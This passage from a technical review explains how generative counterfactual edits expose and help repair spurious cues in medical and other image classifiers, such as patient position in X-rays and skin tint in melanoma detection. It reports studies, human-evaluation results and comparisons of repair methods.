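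Testing a classifier in another hospital may not expose such faults, because some spurious cues hold there too. The difference in patient position was present in both collections. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the X-ray's view in outside images about as well as in familiar ones. The view is the direction of the beam, which usually passes from front to back in a portable bedside X-ray and from back to front when the patient can stand. If men test positive more often than women in every hospital, a classifier that uses sex as a cue will keep some of its accuracy in all of them.

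DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their classifiers' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. About half of the performance disappeared on images from other sources, and some of the rest probably came from cues such as the patient's position. They did not measure how much, so the share due to real disease could be slightly under half or far less.

### Two dermatologists and five skin cancer classifiers

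A generator trained together with the classifier can show more directly what that classifier uses. In 2023, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, took this approach with five classifiers of skin lesions:

- DeepDerm, a reproduction of a classifier that an influential paper had described as performing at the level of dermatologists;
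- the 2018 version of ModelDerm, an academic classifier that later received European approval in a newer version;
- Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, two smartphone apps;
- a classifier that the researchers built to resemble the winner of a 2020 melanoma competition.

The task was to distinguish melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it. The researchers used one collection of 20,260 images taken through a dermatoscope (a magnifying instrument for examining skin) and another of 889 ordinary photographs. They trained a separate generator for each classifier on each collection, using an improved version of progressive exaggeration.

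Each generator made two edits of a picture, one that the classifier scored as benign and one as malignant. Comparing these edits with each other, rather than with the original, cancels out any change that the generator makes to every picture. The researchers also modified the training so that the generator would alter a feature only if this moved the classifier's score in the intended direction. The original method could also alter irrelevant features.

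After removing failed edits and pictures with obvious artefacts, the researchers showed the pairs to two dermatologists in random order, without revealing which picture was which. Each dermatologist independently chose the picture that looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words. They examined thousands of images in total.

The most common difference was in how dark the lesion was, which the dermatologists noted in most pairs for every classifier. The darker lesion was usually the malignant one, which agrees with how dermatologists judge lesions. The exception was ModelDerm on dermatoscope images, a type it had never been trained on. Some classifiers also responded to irregular pigment networks, more colours or a blue-white veil over the lesion, all of which dermatologists consider too.

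Other differences were in the skin around the lesion, and their medical value is doubtful. Brown spots there shifted some classifiers towards "malignant" and others towards "benign". Such spots can indicate age or sun exposure, but no established guideline for diagnosing melanoma includes them. Hair usually shifted predictions towards "benign" in dermatoscope images, perhaps because it hints at where on the body the lesion is. In one case, Scanoma classified a harmless lesion as malignant partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves.

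Pinker skin also affected most of the classifiers. The pink tint often covered the whole picture evenly, which suggested a difference in lighting or camera settings. Changing a picture's colour doesn't require a generator, so DeGrave and colleagues used a program to shift the colours of all 20,260 dermatoscope images. DeepDerm gave pinker images lower malignancy scores, by up to 0.17, while Scanoma gave them higher ones. Both effects matched what the dermatologists had recorded in the edited pairs. This makes the colour effect the audit's best-supported finding. The effects of a pigment network or skin grooves can't be checked in the same way, because no comparable program can add those features without changing anything else.

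In ordinary photographs, darker skin around the lesion consistently made the classifiers more likely to predict "malignant". The effect appeared most often with the competition-style classifier, which had been trained only on light skin. The generators may have changed the lighting along with the skin tone, so it is unclear from the edits which of the two mattered. Either would be a concern for people with dark skin, because many cameras are designed to reproduce light skin accurately and reproduce dark skin less well.

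The number of pairs in which the dermatologists noted a cue does not measure how strongly that cue affects the score. A subtle change could have a large effect and go unnoticed, and the dermatologists could record only what they could put into words. Their agreement with a classifier also did not reliably indicate its accuracy. Scanoma agreed with them most, but some of the other classifiers were more accurate. None of the five performed satisfactorily on a third collection, of 282 images, that none had been trained on.

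### Eyeliner, exposure and possible discoveries

Dermatologists already know what melanoma looks like, so they can judge which of a classifier's cues make sense. Judging cues is harder when a classifier predicts something that doctors can't see in the picture. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, studied several such classifiers at Google, including one that predicted poor blood sugar control from photographs of the outside of the eye.

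They used StylEx, which finds single attributes that affect a classifier's score, on eight prediction tasks. A panel of clinicians, social scientists and engineers watched each attribute change in several pictures and discussed why it might help the classifier. The table gives some of their interpretations.

| Picture | Prediction | Attribute that made it more likely | Panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
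| Outside of the eye | Cataract | Spoke-shaped clouding of the lens | Known sign |
| Retina | High blood pressure | Narrower arteries | Known sign |
| Retina | Smoker | Wider veins | Known association |
| Chest X-ray | Abnormal | Enlarged left side of the heart | Known sign |
| Outside of the eye | Low haemoglobin | Thicker eyeliner | Confounded by sex and age |
| Chest X-ray | Abnormal | Darker image | Probably confounded by portable X-rays of sicker patients |
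| Outside of the eye | Poor blood sugar control | Paler edge of the eyelid | Possibly new, perhaps a sign of gland disease |
| Retina | Male | More visible vessels behind the retina | Possibly new, and the opposite of what earlier research suggested |

(The paper's abstract describes the abnormal X-rays as under-exposed, but its results describe darker, over-exposed images.)

For most tasks, the classifier also predicted sex and age, so the researchers could check whether an attribute affected those predictions. Thicker eyeliner raised the scores for both "female" and low haemoglobin. Since low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, the panel concluded that the classifier was probably using make-up as a sign of sex.

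Knowing how the pictures were collected sometimes changed the interpretation. Clinicians were surprised that a thicker grey ring around the cornea lowered the classifier's score for poor blood sugar control, because the ring and high blood sugar both become more common with age. The photographs came from a screening programme that referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older people who remained tended to be healthier.

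A plausible explanation can also be wrong for a particular collection. When a classifier predicted patients' recorded race from X-rays, higher collarbones lowered its score for "Black". The panel had expected the opposite, because portable X-rays tend to show the collarbones higher and Black patients in the United States are hospitalised more often. But in this collection, 75.9% of White patients' X-rays had the front-to-back view typical of portable machines, compared with 68.9% of Black patients' X-rays. That could explain the result, although the panel wanted further investigation.

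Lang and colleagues acknowledge that the panel's interpretations are hypotheses, and the possible discoveries need particular caution. They meant to study classifiers with an AUC of about 0.8 or more, but the one for blood sugar reached only 0.70. One expert in each field chose which attributes the panel would discuss, partly by whether the change looked physiologically plausible. This would tend to exclude the strangest spurious cues, so the panel may have missed some of the classifiers' faults.

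### Removing a pacemaker from an X-ray

Someone who already suspects a cue can edit it directly and see whether the diagnosis changes. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) developed FastDiME to do this in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*. For example, it can add a pacemaker to a chest X-ray or remove one.

A separate classifier that recognises pacemakers guides the edit. The diagnostic classifier only scores the X-ray before and after the edit, so a change in its output can't come from an adversarial pattern designed to fool it.

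FastDiME is faster than DiME because it replaces DiME's full denoising runs with the one-step estimate. DiME took 12 hours and 10 minutes to edit 1,000 faces. FastDiME took 36 minutes without its mask (about 20 times as fast) and 46 minutes with it (about 16 times as fast).

The mask keeps the rest of the patient unchanged. At each step *t*, the program compares the estimated clean picture with the original *x*₀ and sets the mask *M*ₜ to 1 where they differ noticeably and to 0 elsewhere. It then replaces the current noisy picture with

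*M*ₜ · *x*ₜ + (1 − *M*ₜ) · *x*ₜ°,

where *x*ₜ is the edited picture and *x*ₜ° is the original with the same amount of noise. The edit therefore survives only inside the mask. The program does the same to the estimated clean picture, using the original without noise. It starts masking halfway through, because earlier estimates are too blurred to show where the edit belongs. Guidance continues while the mask is in use, so later steps can correct an edit that the mask has partly undone. ACE, by contrast, restores the unchanged regions at the end without guidance, which could change the label back.

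To test the method, Weng and colleagues trained diagnostic classifiers on data in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the diseased images contained the cue. At 50%, the cue gave no information about the disease. The table shows the average absolute change in the diagnostic score when FastDiME added or removed the cue.

| Diagnosis | Cue | Cue in 100% of diseased images | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
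| Collapsed lung | Chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant skin lesion | Ruler marks | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The change grew with the skew for all three cues. However, the score also moved by 0.12 for the pacemaker classifier trained on balanced data, which had no reason to rely on pacemakers. Its individual scores moved up and down without a consistent direction, probably because of small side effects of the edits, and the average changes from removing and adding a pacemaker were both within 0.02 of zero. For the fully skewed classifier, removing a pacemaker lowered the score by 0.40 on average and adding one raised it by 0.26.

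The chest drain result shows that a small change in a classifier's score after an edit can be misleading. The fully skewed classifier depended on drains, since its AUC fell from 0.98 on similarly skewed images to 0.65 on balanced ones. Yet editing the drain changed its score by only 0.13. The edits may have been too weak, as they changed the drain-recognising classifier's confidence by an average of 0.22, compared with 0.76 for the pacemaker edits. A small change in score is therefore evidence that a classifier doesn't rely on a cue only if the edit actually removed or added that cue.

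An edit can also change more than the intended feature. If pacemakers and enlarged hearts usually appear together in the generator's training images, removing the pacemaker might also shrink the heart. Weng and colleagues reduced this risk by training the guiding classifier only on diseased patients, so that it could not use signs of the disease to recognise the device. The mask also helps, but some of their face edits still changed more than intended.

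DeCoDEx, which Nima Fathi and colleagues published in 2024, instead edits the signs of disease and tries to leave the cue unchanged. It uses a separate detector for artefacts such as medical devices to steer the diffusion model, so that editing the X-ray does not also add or remove a device.

### Changing the view of an X-ray

A mask suits a pacemaker, which takes up a small part of the picture, but the view affects the whole X-ray. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, edit the view with a causal model. Their generator, RadCF, treats an X-ray as

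*x* = *f*(*u*, view, sex, age, effusion),

where effusion means fluid around the lungs and *u* is a code for everything else about the picture, such as the patient's anatomy. An edit has three steps:

1. Run the generator backwards with the true view, sex, age and effusion status to find *u*.
2. Change the view and keep the other values.
3. Run the generator forwards with the same *u*.

RadCF is a flow-matching model, which can run in both directions. The researchers trained it on one large collection of X-rays and then adapted it to others. Adapting it took far fewer new images than training a generator from scratch, which matters because hospitals often can't pool their data.

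To test whether such edits expose a spurious cue, the researchers created one by selecting training images so that the view predicted effusion. They varied the strength of this link across ten levels. At the strongest, 81% of the back-to-front X-rays showed effusion, compared with 0.6% of the front-to-back ones. The researchers then changed the view in test images and counted how often the classifier's answer about effusion changed.

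The share of changed answers rose from 11% at the weakest setting to 47% at the strongest. Ordinary alterations, such as flipping the image or changing its brightness, caused no such rise, so the classifiers had not just become more sensitive to any change. On real images, the ten classifiers' AUCs ranged from 0.72 to 0.84 and fell somewhat as the skew grew, but an AUC of 0.72 from a single classifier would not have shown whether the view was responsible.

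In a separate experiment, Xing and colleagues tried to remove the fault by adding view-edited X-rays to the training data, a technique called counterfactual augmentation. They compared it with duplicating X-rays that had rare combinations of view and effusion, and with ordinary augmentation, which crops, rotates and recolours the images. The table gives the results under the strongest skew.

| Training data | Share of answers changed by a new view | AUC on real images | AUC on view-edited images | Difference in AUC between the two views |
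|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.593 | 0.703 | 0.531 | 0.084 |
| Copies of rare combinations | 0.468 | 0.734 | 0.581 | 0.030 |
| Ordinary augmentation | 0.655 | 0.714 | 0.528 | 0.036 |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 0.115 | 0.712 | 0.683 | 0.071 |

Counterfactual augmentation reduced the share of changed answers from 0.593 to 0.115. The figure without augmentation varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.197, but the reduction is still large. The benefit is much less clear on real X-rays, where the AUC and the difference between the two views barely improved. Copying rare combinations did better on both measures, but left the classifier much more sensitive to edited views.

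A classifier trained on a generator's edits might learn to ignore the peculiarities of those edits while still relying on the view in real X-rays. The researchers tried to prevent this by making the training images with one version of RadCF and testing the result with another. But the two versions are closely related, so they may share some peculiarities, which could explain why the improvement was so much larger on edited images than on real ones.

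Interpreting a changed answer as reliance on the view also requires causal assumptions. One is that no hidden confounder influences both the image and the listed variables. Another is that *u* is independent of those variables, so it carries no information about the original view. Xing and colleagues say that real data probably violate the first assumption, and that images and labels alone cannot show whether they do.

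Tubes are more likely to appear in bedside X-rays, but medical devices were not among the listed variables in this experiment. Changing the view might therefore add or remove a tube, and the classifier might be responding to the tube rather than the view.

The researchers found evidence that the second assumption did not fully hold either. A linear classifier could identify the original view from *u* with an AUC of 0.967 in one version of the model. In another test, a separate effusion classifier's output matched the original effusion status in only 72.6% of the X-rays whose view RadCF had changed. Some of the mismatches must come from that classifier's mistakes, but some edits may have changed the fluid as well as the view.

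These side effects probably account for only a small part of the 0.593. When the researchers trained the same kind of classifier with the weakest skew, changing the view altered only 7% of its answers. Most of the increase must therefore come from the planted link with the view, either directly or through something that changes with the view, such as a tube.

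## Checking that an exposed cue belongs to the classifier and not to the generator

A classifier can respond to changes in an edited picture that a person doesn't notice. An investigator who attributes a label flip to the wrong change may report a cue that the classifier doesn't use or miss one that it does. These errors can occur when the generator changes two things at once, can't draw the cue, or flips the label with faint noise while the visible change has no effect.

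### Two changes in one edit

In the CelebA photographs, blond hair is correlated with being a woman, and both a generator and a classifier can learn this correlation. If an edit turns a blond woman into a dark-haired man and the "blond" score falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the classifier may be responding to the hair, the gender or both. The table gives invented scores for each possibility.

| Picture | Classifier reads hair | Classifier reads gender | Classifier reads both |
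|---|---|---|---|
| Blond woman | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Dark-haired woman | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Blond man | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Dark-haired man | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Only pictures of dark-haired women and blond men distinguish the three classifiers, so the investigator has to hold one factor fixed while changing the other. For a similar reason, Delzer and Bender recommend that each edit ideally change only one concept. The artefact detector that Fathi and colleagues built into DeCoDEx serves this purpose. But these informative pictures are the rarest in the generator's training data, so it may fail to produce them, as C-VCE failed to draw bearded women.

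A generator can also change a second attribute without having learned any such link. Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation*, found this in a model that edits the race, sex or disease status shown in a chest X-ray. The model often failed to make the requested change without extra training, so its developers had added a stage that rewards the generator when separate classifiers detect the requested attributes in the edited image.

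That stage also rewarded the attributes that should have stayed the same. Suppose a patient has mild fluid around the lungs, and the disease classifier gives the original X-ray a probability of 0.65. When the generator changes the patient's race, the training still pushes the disease probability towards 1, so the fluid becomes more obvious. Xia and colleagues call this attribute amplification.

When the generator changed the patients' sex in X-rays, it also made sick and healthy patients easier to tell apart. A disease classifier trained on real X-rays had an AUC of 94.2% on real images and 97.8% on the altered ones. Using the original probability (0.65, for example) as the target for any attribute that should not change cut this increase from 3.6 percentage points to 0.3.

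Amplification could make a disease classifier look as if it relied on sex when it doesn't, because its scores would change whenever the generator changed the patient's sex. The direction of the change can distinguish amplification from real reliance on sex. If the classifier relies on sex, its scores should move one way when the generator changes men to women and the other way when it changes women to men. Amplification should instead raise the scores of sick patients and lower those of healthy ones, whichever way the sex changes.

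Diffusion models have the same problem for a different reason. Many use the same exaggeration as the diffusion model in *DiG-IN*, with a list of attributes in place of the caption:

*ε*(none) + *ω* · [*ε*(all attributes) − *ε*(none)],

where *ε* is the predicted noise and *ω* is the strength of the guidance. Suppose the smile contributes 1 unit to the difference and the person's age contributes 0.5. With *ω* = 3, the smile gets 3 units and the age 1.5, although the user asked only for a smile. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, give each group of attributes its own weight. With a weight of 3 for the smile and 1 for everything else, the age would stay at 0.5.

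With a single weight, one smile edit also made the person look older and added glasses. In a mammogram, changing breast density added circular skin markers. An investigator could easily conclude that a density classifier relies on those markers, when the generator had added them. For attributes that should not have changed, editing the patient's sex on chest X-rays raised the AUC by 10.7 points with a single weight and by 0.6 with separate weights. Someone still has to list the attributes and decide which should stay fixed, so the method can't protect a feature that nobody has labelled.

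Xia and colleagues also reversed their edits to see whether they recovered the original picture. The difference from the original grew as they strengthened the single weight and stayed lower with separate weights. In the mammogram example, the extra skin markers remained after the reversal. Failure to recover the original shows that the edit changed or lost something it should have kept. Success is weaker evidence that the edit was sound, because a generator that always adds a marker during the edit and removes it during the reversal would still recover the original.

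### Cues that the generator cannot draw

If an autoencoder blurs away a small hospital marker, searching its latent code will never produce an edit of that marker. The investigator will see only changes to the lungs and may conclude that the classifier is sound. StylEx's generator had a similar problem with diseased retinas until its developers included the classifier in the training.

A simple check, which doesn't require a suspected cue, is to pass a photograph through the generator without editing it and compare the classifier's scores before and after. If the score falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the generator has probably lost or altered something that the classifier uses, even if nobody can see what. An unchanged score is less informative, because a diffusion editor that starts from the photograph can preserve a marker that it could never add to another picture.

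A second generator helps because it has different gaps. If it draws the same cue, the cue is less likely to be a quirk of either generator, as with the water cue for "great white shark". Agreement is weaker evidence if both generators were trained on the same photographs, since both may have learned the same link between hair and gender. If the second generator does not draw the cue, it may be unable to draw it.

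### Label flips caused by faint noise

An edit may darken a person's hair slightly and also add a pattern too faint to see. If the pattern changes the classifier's label, the hair colour is incidental. Encoding the edited picture and decoding it again usually removes faint patterns, so the investigator can check whether the new label remains. The original photograph should go through the same process, in case that alone changes the label. The second reading used to verify DiDAE's flips is a related check.

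If the edited image keeps its new label after re-encoding and the original keeps its old one, fragile noise probably did not cause the flip. The check does not identify which of the visible changes did. If the flip disappears, noise may have caused it, or re-encoding may have blurred a small but real cue such as a copyright tag. A pattern that the search found through one encoder and decoder may survive another pass through them, so using a different encoder makes the check stricter.

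Editing a real image by hand removes the generator from the test. Researchers have done this by pasting a source tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari and by swapping the side markers of two X-rays. If the edit flips the label and pasting an unrelated patch of the same size does not, the edit was enough to change the label on that image. Nobody can change a person's apparent gender or the view of an X-ray this way, though, and a clumsy edit may fail where a better one would have flipped the label.

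### Planted cues and the people who looked for them

Most of these checks start from a change somebody has already noticed. To measure how often people notice the right change, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 cues in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet (*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*). They used nine tools to make pictures of whatever triggered each planted label. For each tool, 100 people saw ten pictures per cue and chose the cue from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

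With the best tool, people answered correctly 49% of the time on average. If they guessed at random whenever they did not recognise a cue, they would have recognised it about 42% of the time, since 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.125 ≈ 0.49. Two of the best tools made patches with a trained image generator, and another searched for real photographs that resembled such patches. Three tools showed no convincing sign of working. People who saw the pictures from all nine tools did best overall, but not by a statistically significant margin.

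Success depended heavily on the kind of cue:

| Planted cue | Example | How often the cue produced the planted label |
|---|---|---|
| Small picture pasted into the image | A smiley turns any picture into "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style of the whole image | A jellybean texture turns a piggy bank into "ruler" | 82–100% |
| Object in the photograph | A fork turns any picture into "cicada" | 31–43% |

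No tool reliably helped people find the style cues, even though these cues almost always changed the network's label. Some tools did reveal the object cues, which affected the network much less. A cue's strength is therefore a poor predictor of whether people will find it. Several of the tools produce only a small patch, which can't easily show the style of a whole image. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) suggests that people may also find such styles too hard to interpret.

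The competition used the same network and produced a new record, but the style cues remained difficult. Entrants also had to name four secret objects without a list of options, which is closer to a real audit. Two of the five entries identified all four: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Both compared the altered network with an unaltered one, but an auditor rarely has a clean copy of the classifier.

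The other entries show why a second generator is useful. One entry, which adjusted pixels directly, identified the carrot but guessed "Christmas tree" for the potted plant. Another, which refined its pictures with a diffusion model, identified the potted plant but guessed "basket" for the carrot. Together they had all four answers, but someone who did not know the answers would still have had to choose between a carrot and a basket. Pasting each into real photographs could have shown which was correct.

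Casper and colleagues caution that planted cues tend to be unusually strong, so they may be much easier to find than real faults. The multiple-choice format makes them even easier to find, because the right answer is one of the options.

Adebayo and colleagues tested what happens without that help. Their 200 participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale of 1 to 5, and only one of two groups knew which spurious cues might be present. Without explanations, both groups gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 4. In the uninformed group, each of the three explanation methods lowered the median only to 3, so people became less sure but did not reject the classifier. In the informed group, heatmaps and lists of influential training images also lowered it to 3, while a method that measures the effect of a named concept lowered it to 2.

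None of those methods used a generator. A heatmap can highlight a hospital tag only in a picture that contains one, whereas a generator can add a tag to a picture that doesn't. This removes one obstacle for an investigator who suspects nothing, but they still have to notice the tag and realise that it matters. *Explainer Divergence Scores* (2022) argues, more hopefully, that some explanations may detect unknown spurious cues.

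### What people learn from edited pictures

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, compared counterfactual images with a much simpler explanation, a grid of 50 unedited pictures sorted by the classifier's score. The pictures showed computer-drawn animals made of blocks. Each animal's label depended on the position of its legs, and the researchers had also linked the label to the animal's colour and the shape of its blocks. Of 240 participants, 192 gave usable answers. Each participant saw one kind of explanation and judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier.

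| Attribute | Did the classifier rely on it? | Correct with counterfactual images | Correct with sorted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | Yes | 100% | 85.9% |
| Colour of the animal | Yes | 82.3% | 59.2% |
| Shape of the blocks | Somewhat | 90.3% | 93.0% |
| Background | No | 79.0% | 95.8% |
| Posture | No | 71.0% | 70.4% |
| Average | | 84.5% | 80.8% |

The overall difference was small and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.441, effect size *r* = 0.091). Counterfactual images made the colour cue much easier to find but led more people to suspect the background. A third group saw concepts that a program had extracted from the network and averaged 32.2%, worse than guessing.

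The background did change slightly in the edited pictures. Sixt and colleagues measured this with a separate network, trained on animals whose attributes had no link to the label. On a scale from 0 to 1, the position of the legs changed by 0.662 on average over a full series of edits, the colour by 0.440 and the background by 0.045. Of the 21 participants who mentioned the background change, 12 concluded that it mattered, and they gave nearly all of their group's wrong answers about the background.

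This happened even though there was no separate generator. The classifier was an invertible network, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, scores those numbers, and can run backwards to turn an altered list into a picture. Using the classifier as the generator therefore does not guarantee that every visible change is relevant.

Counterfactual images seem to explain a classifier far better than heatmaps do. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked 118 people, most with no experience in health care, to predict a pneumonia classifier's answers on 12 chest X-rays. Each person could slide between the original X-ray and either an edited version or one of two kinds of heatmap. People with edited X-rays predicted the answers more accurately than those with heatmaps, by about 1.5 standard deviations (*d* = 1.47 and 1.55), and were more satisfied with the explanations (*d*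 = 0.70 and 0.64).

However, the edited X-ray largely reveals the classifier's original answer. The generator was trained to reverse that answer, so if the lungs become clearer, the original answer was almost certainly "pneumonia". A participant can work this out without knowing what the classifier relies on. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a study that avoids this problem. Participants saw explanations for a few practice pictures, then predicted the classifier's answers on new pictures without explanations. They predicted less accurately after seeing uninformative explanations than after seeing none.

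Mertes and colleagues also asked participants to describe what the classifier based its decisions on, and the counterfactual group again did better (*d* = 0.85 and 0.66). But answers earned full credit only if they described how cloudy or clear the lungs were, because cloudiness defined the label in the training data. A participant who noticed that the classifier relied on something outside the lungs would have scored zero. The study is good evidence that edited X-rays communicate a texture better than heatmaps do, but it could not show whether they help people find a spurious cue.

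Some studies measure trust, which is a poor sign of success when the classifier may be faulty. The participants who saw edited X-rays trusted the classifier more than those who saw one of the heatmaps (*d* = 0.58). But a good explanation of a Clever Hans classifier should lower an auditor's trust in it. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) found that, among 818 participants, those who better understood visual explanations of biased models trusted the models less.

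Carnemolla and colleagues judged DEXTER's pictures by how well they agreed with heatmaps. This measure is also indirect, because a picture that agrees with a mistaken heatmap is mistaken in the same way.

### Why a realistic edit can still mislead

An edited picture can be realistic, in that it looks like a photograph, without being faithful, in that it shows what the classifier uses. Suppose a classifier recognises diabetic eye disease by the tint of one clinic's camera. An edit that adds small haemorrhages and shifts the tint slightly could flip the label because of the tint alone, yet an ophthalmologist would see a convincing diseased eye. The Ferrari with the pasted tag was the opposite case, an unnatural picture that revealed a cue the classifier did use.

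In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) tested how realistic such edits can be. They used DVCE to add signs of diabetic eye disease to photographs of healthy retinas and to remove them from photographs of diseased ones. Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers, including some of the study's authors, then tried to pick out the edited photograph from sets of one edited and two real photographs. They succeeded 36.3% of the time, when guessing would give 33%. Edits made by an older method without a diffusion model were much easier to spot, and ophthalmologists found about 90% of them. The experts identified edited cross-sectional scans of the retina more often than they would have by guessing.

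Five ophthalmologists then graded 20 real and 20 edited photographs as healthy or diseased. They agreed with the intended label on 81% of the real photographs and 78% of the edited ones. The researchers had chosen edited photographs that most participants in the earlier test had taken for real, so the result may not hold for less convincing edits. With so few photographs, the true difference in agreement between real and edited photographs could also be larger.

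The study aimed to make pictures for teaching doctors and patients, and the results are encouraging for that purpose. They are much weaker evidence of what the classifier uses. As with DVCE's edits of everyday photographs, the ordinary classifier alone often produced barely visible changes, and clear lesions appeared in healthy eyes only with a robust helper. The helper was less accurate than the ordinary classifier (74% against 81%, averaged over healthy and diseased eyes), and some of the lesions that the ophthalmologists recognised may reflect what the helper had learned.

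The X-ray study by Mertes and colleagues shows more directly that a generator can learn to imitate a class without learning which features a classifier uses. They trained an ordinary CycleGAN to make healthy X-rays resemble pneumonia and vice versa, without involving the classifier. Its edits changed the classifier's prediction in only 37.75% of cases. When they added the classifier's output to the training, the share rose to 94.68%.

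## Retraining the classifier on what the generator exposed

A false counterfactual can help to repair the fault it reveals. Its spurious cue points to one label and its object to another, and such pictures are usually too rare in the training data to stop a classifier from relying on the cue. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced a method that collects them. Distillation usually means training one model on the judgments of another. In counterfactual knowledge distillation, or CFKD, the judgments come from a teacher, who may be a person. One round has five steps:

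1. A generator edits each training photograph until the classifier changes its label.
2. The teacher compares the photograph with the edited picture and decides whether the object changed or only a spurious cue.
3. If only a spurious cue changed, the edited picture joins the training data with the photograph's original label.
4. If the object changed, the program discards the edited picture.
5. The classifier trains on the enlarged collection.

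For example, a classifier may have learned to associate blond hair with women. Given a photograph of a blond woman, the generator searches for an edit that makes the classifier label the picture "not blond", and finds one that makes her look male but leaves her hair unchanged. The teacher labels the edited picture "blond" because the hair is still blond, and the picture goes into the training data with that label, giving the classifier another example of a blond man to learn from.

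Suppose the training data contain 392 blond women, 8 blond men, 392 dark-haired men and 8 dark-haired women. Gender alone predicts the hair label for 784 of the 800 people, or 98%. If half of the edits to the two large groups are false counterfactuals, adding them to the training data contributes 196 blond men and 196 dark-haired women. Gender then predicts the label for only 784 of 1,192 pictures, or 66%, so training pushes the classifier much more strongly to use hair color.

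In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) found that CFKD still worked on squares and watermarked faces when the cue matched the label perfectly. Methods that give rare images more weight cannot be used in that case, because the rare groups contain no images.

How much retraining helps depends heavily on the generator. On the squares, average group accuracy rose from 51.1% to 94.5% with edits from SCE, but did not change with edits from ACE or DiME. On tissue images, only SCE helped, raising accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7%. DiME and FastDiME lowered it to 48.4% and 50.8%.

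### Who the teacher can be

A person can act as teacher by judging pairs of pictures. This requires knowledge of the subject but not of machine learning, although judging thousands of pairs is slow. A program can also judge the pairs if it has a mask showing where the object is, by checking whether most of the change falls inside the mask. If someone has already recorded what each direction of editing means, a program can use those metadata instead. Most experiments use an unbiased model as the teacher, a second classifier trained on data without the spurious correlation. If it gives the edited picture the original label, the picture counts as a false counterfactual.

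In a test on the squares, the unbiased model, a person and the mask program all improved the classifier as teachers, with the unbiased model doing best. A teacher that decided at random reduced accuracy to chance, which shows that bad labels do harm, but not that the extra pictures are useless without a teacher. In a more informative comparison with ordinary augmentation, adding random variations made by a diffusion model raised accuracy on the squares only to 54.9% and did not improve it on tissue or blond hair.

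Using an unbiased model as the teacher makes the results look better than they would be in practice, because a developer with a Clever Hans classifier rarely has such a model. Training one requires data in which the cue and the label are unrelated, and anyone with enough of those data could train the classifier on them directly. Bender and colleagues also found that CFKD improved classifiers even when the training data had no planted correlation, and suggested that the teacher was passing on information about other, unknown confounders. This may be useful, but it means that part of the improvement comes from information that competing methods did not receive.

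The DiDAE study by Bender and colleagues reduces the work for a human teacher, who can label each direction of edits once from a collage of examples because every DiDAE edit moves along a known direction. With *Q* directions, *M* classifiers and *J* edits per direction, judging every picture takes *Q* × *M* × *J* decisions, while judging directions takes *Q*. For 10 directions, 5 classifiers and 200 edits per direction, that is 10 decisions instead of 10,000.

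Labelling directions works as well as judging every picture when each direction has one clear meaning. On the squares, labelling directions closed 80.1% of the gap to perfect group accuracy (a Gain of 80.1), against 79.2% when an unbiased model judged every picture. On faces, labelling directions lowered Gain from 32.7 to 20.9. The directions there mix attributes more, and a single decision accepts or rejects every picture made along a direction.

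### Five repairs with very little data

Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four other repairs in April 2026, using the skewed collections whose failures opened this subject. In most of them, each rare group had only eight training images and two validation images. The repairs all started from the same faulty classifiers:

- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, using equal numbers of images from every group.
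- Group DRO trains the whole network and gives more weight to groups with large errors.
- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's activations that represents the cue, and moves all images to the same position along it.
- RR-ClArC finds the same direction and penalises the classifier for responding to it.
- CFKD used SCE to make four edits of each image, with an unbiased model as teacher.

RR-ClArC minimises

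*ordinary error* + *λ*(*g* · *v*)²,

where *v* is the direction of the cue and *g* is the gradient of the score with respect to the activations. In the earlier two-number example, the score was *a* + 3*b*, with *b* for the background. Here *g* = (1, 3) and *v* = (0, 1), so the penalty is 9*λ*. It disappears only when the score no longer depends on the background.

All the methods except CFKD need group labels, and in the main comparison those labels were correct. The table shows average group accuracy on test images, in percent.

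| Task | Before repair | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smile with watermark | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Cancer in tissue, only one rare group | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
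| Stage of an ovarian follicle | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

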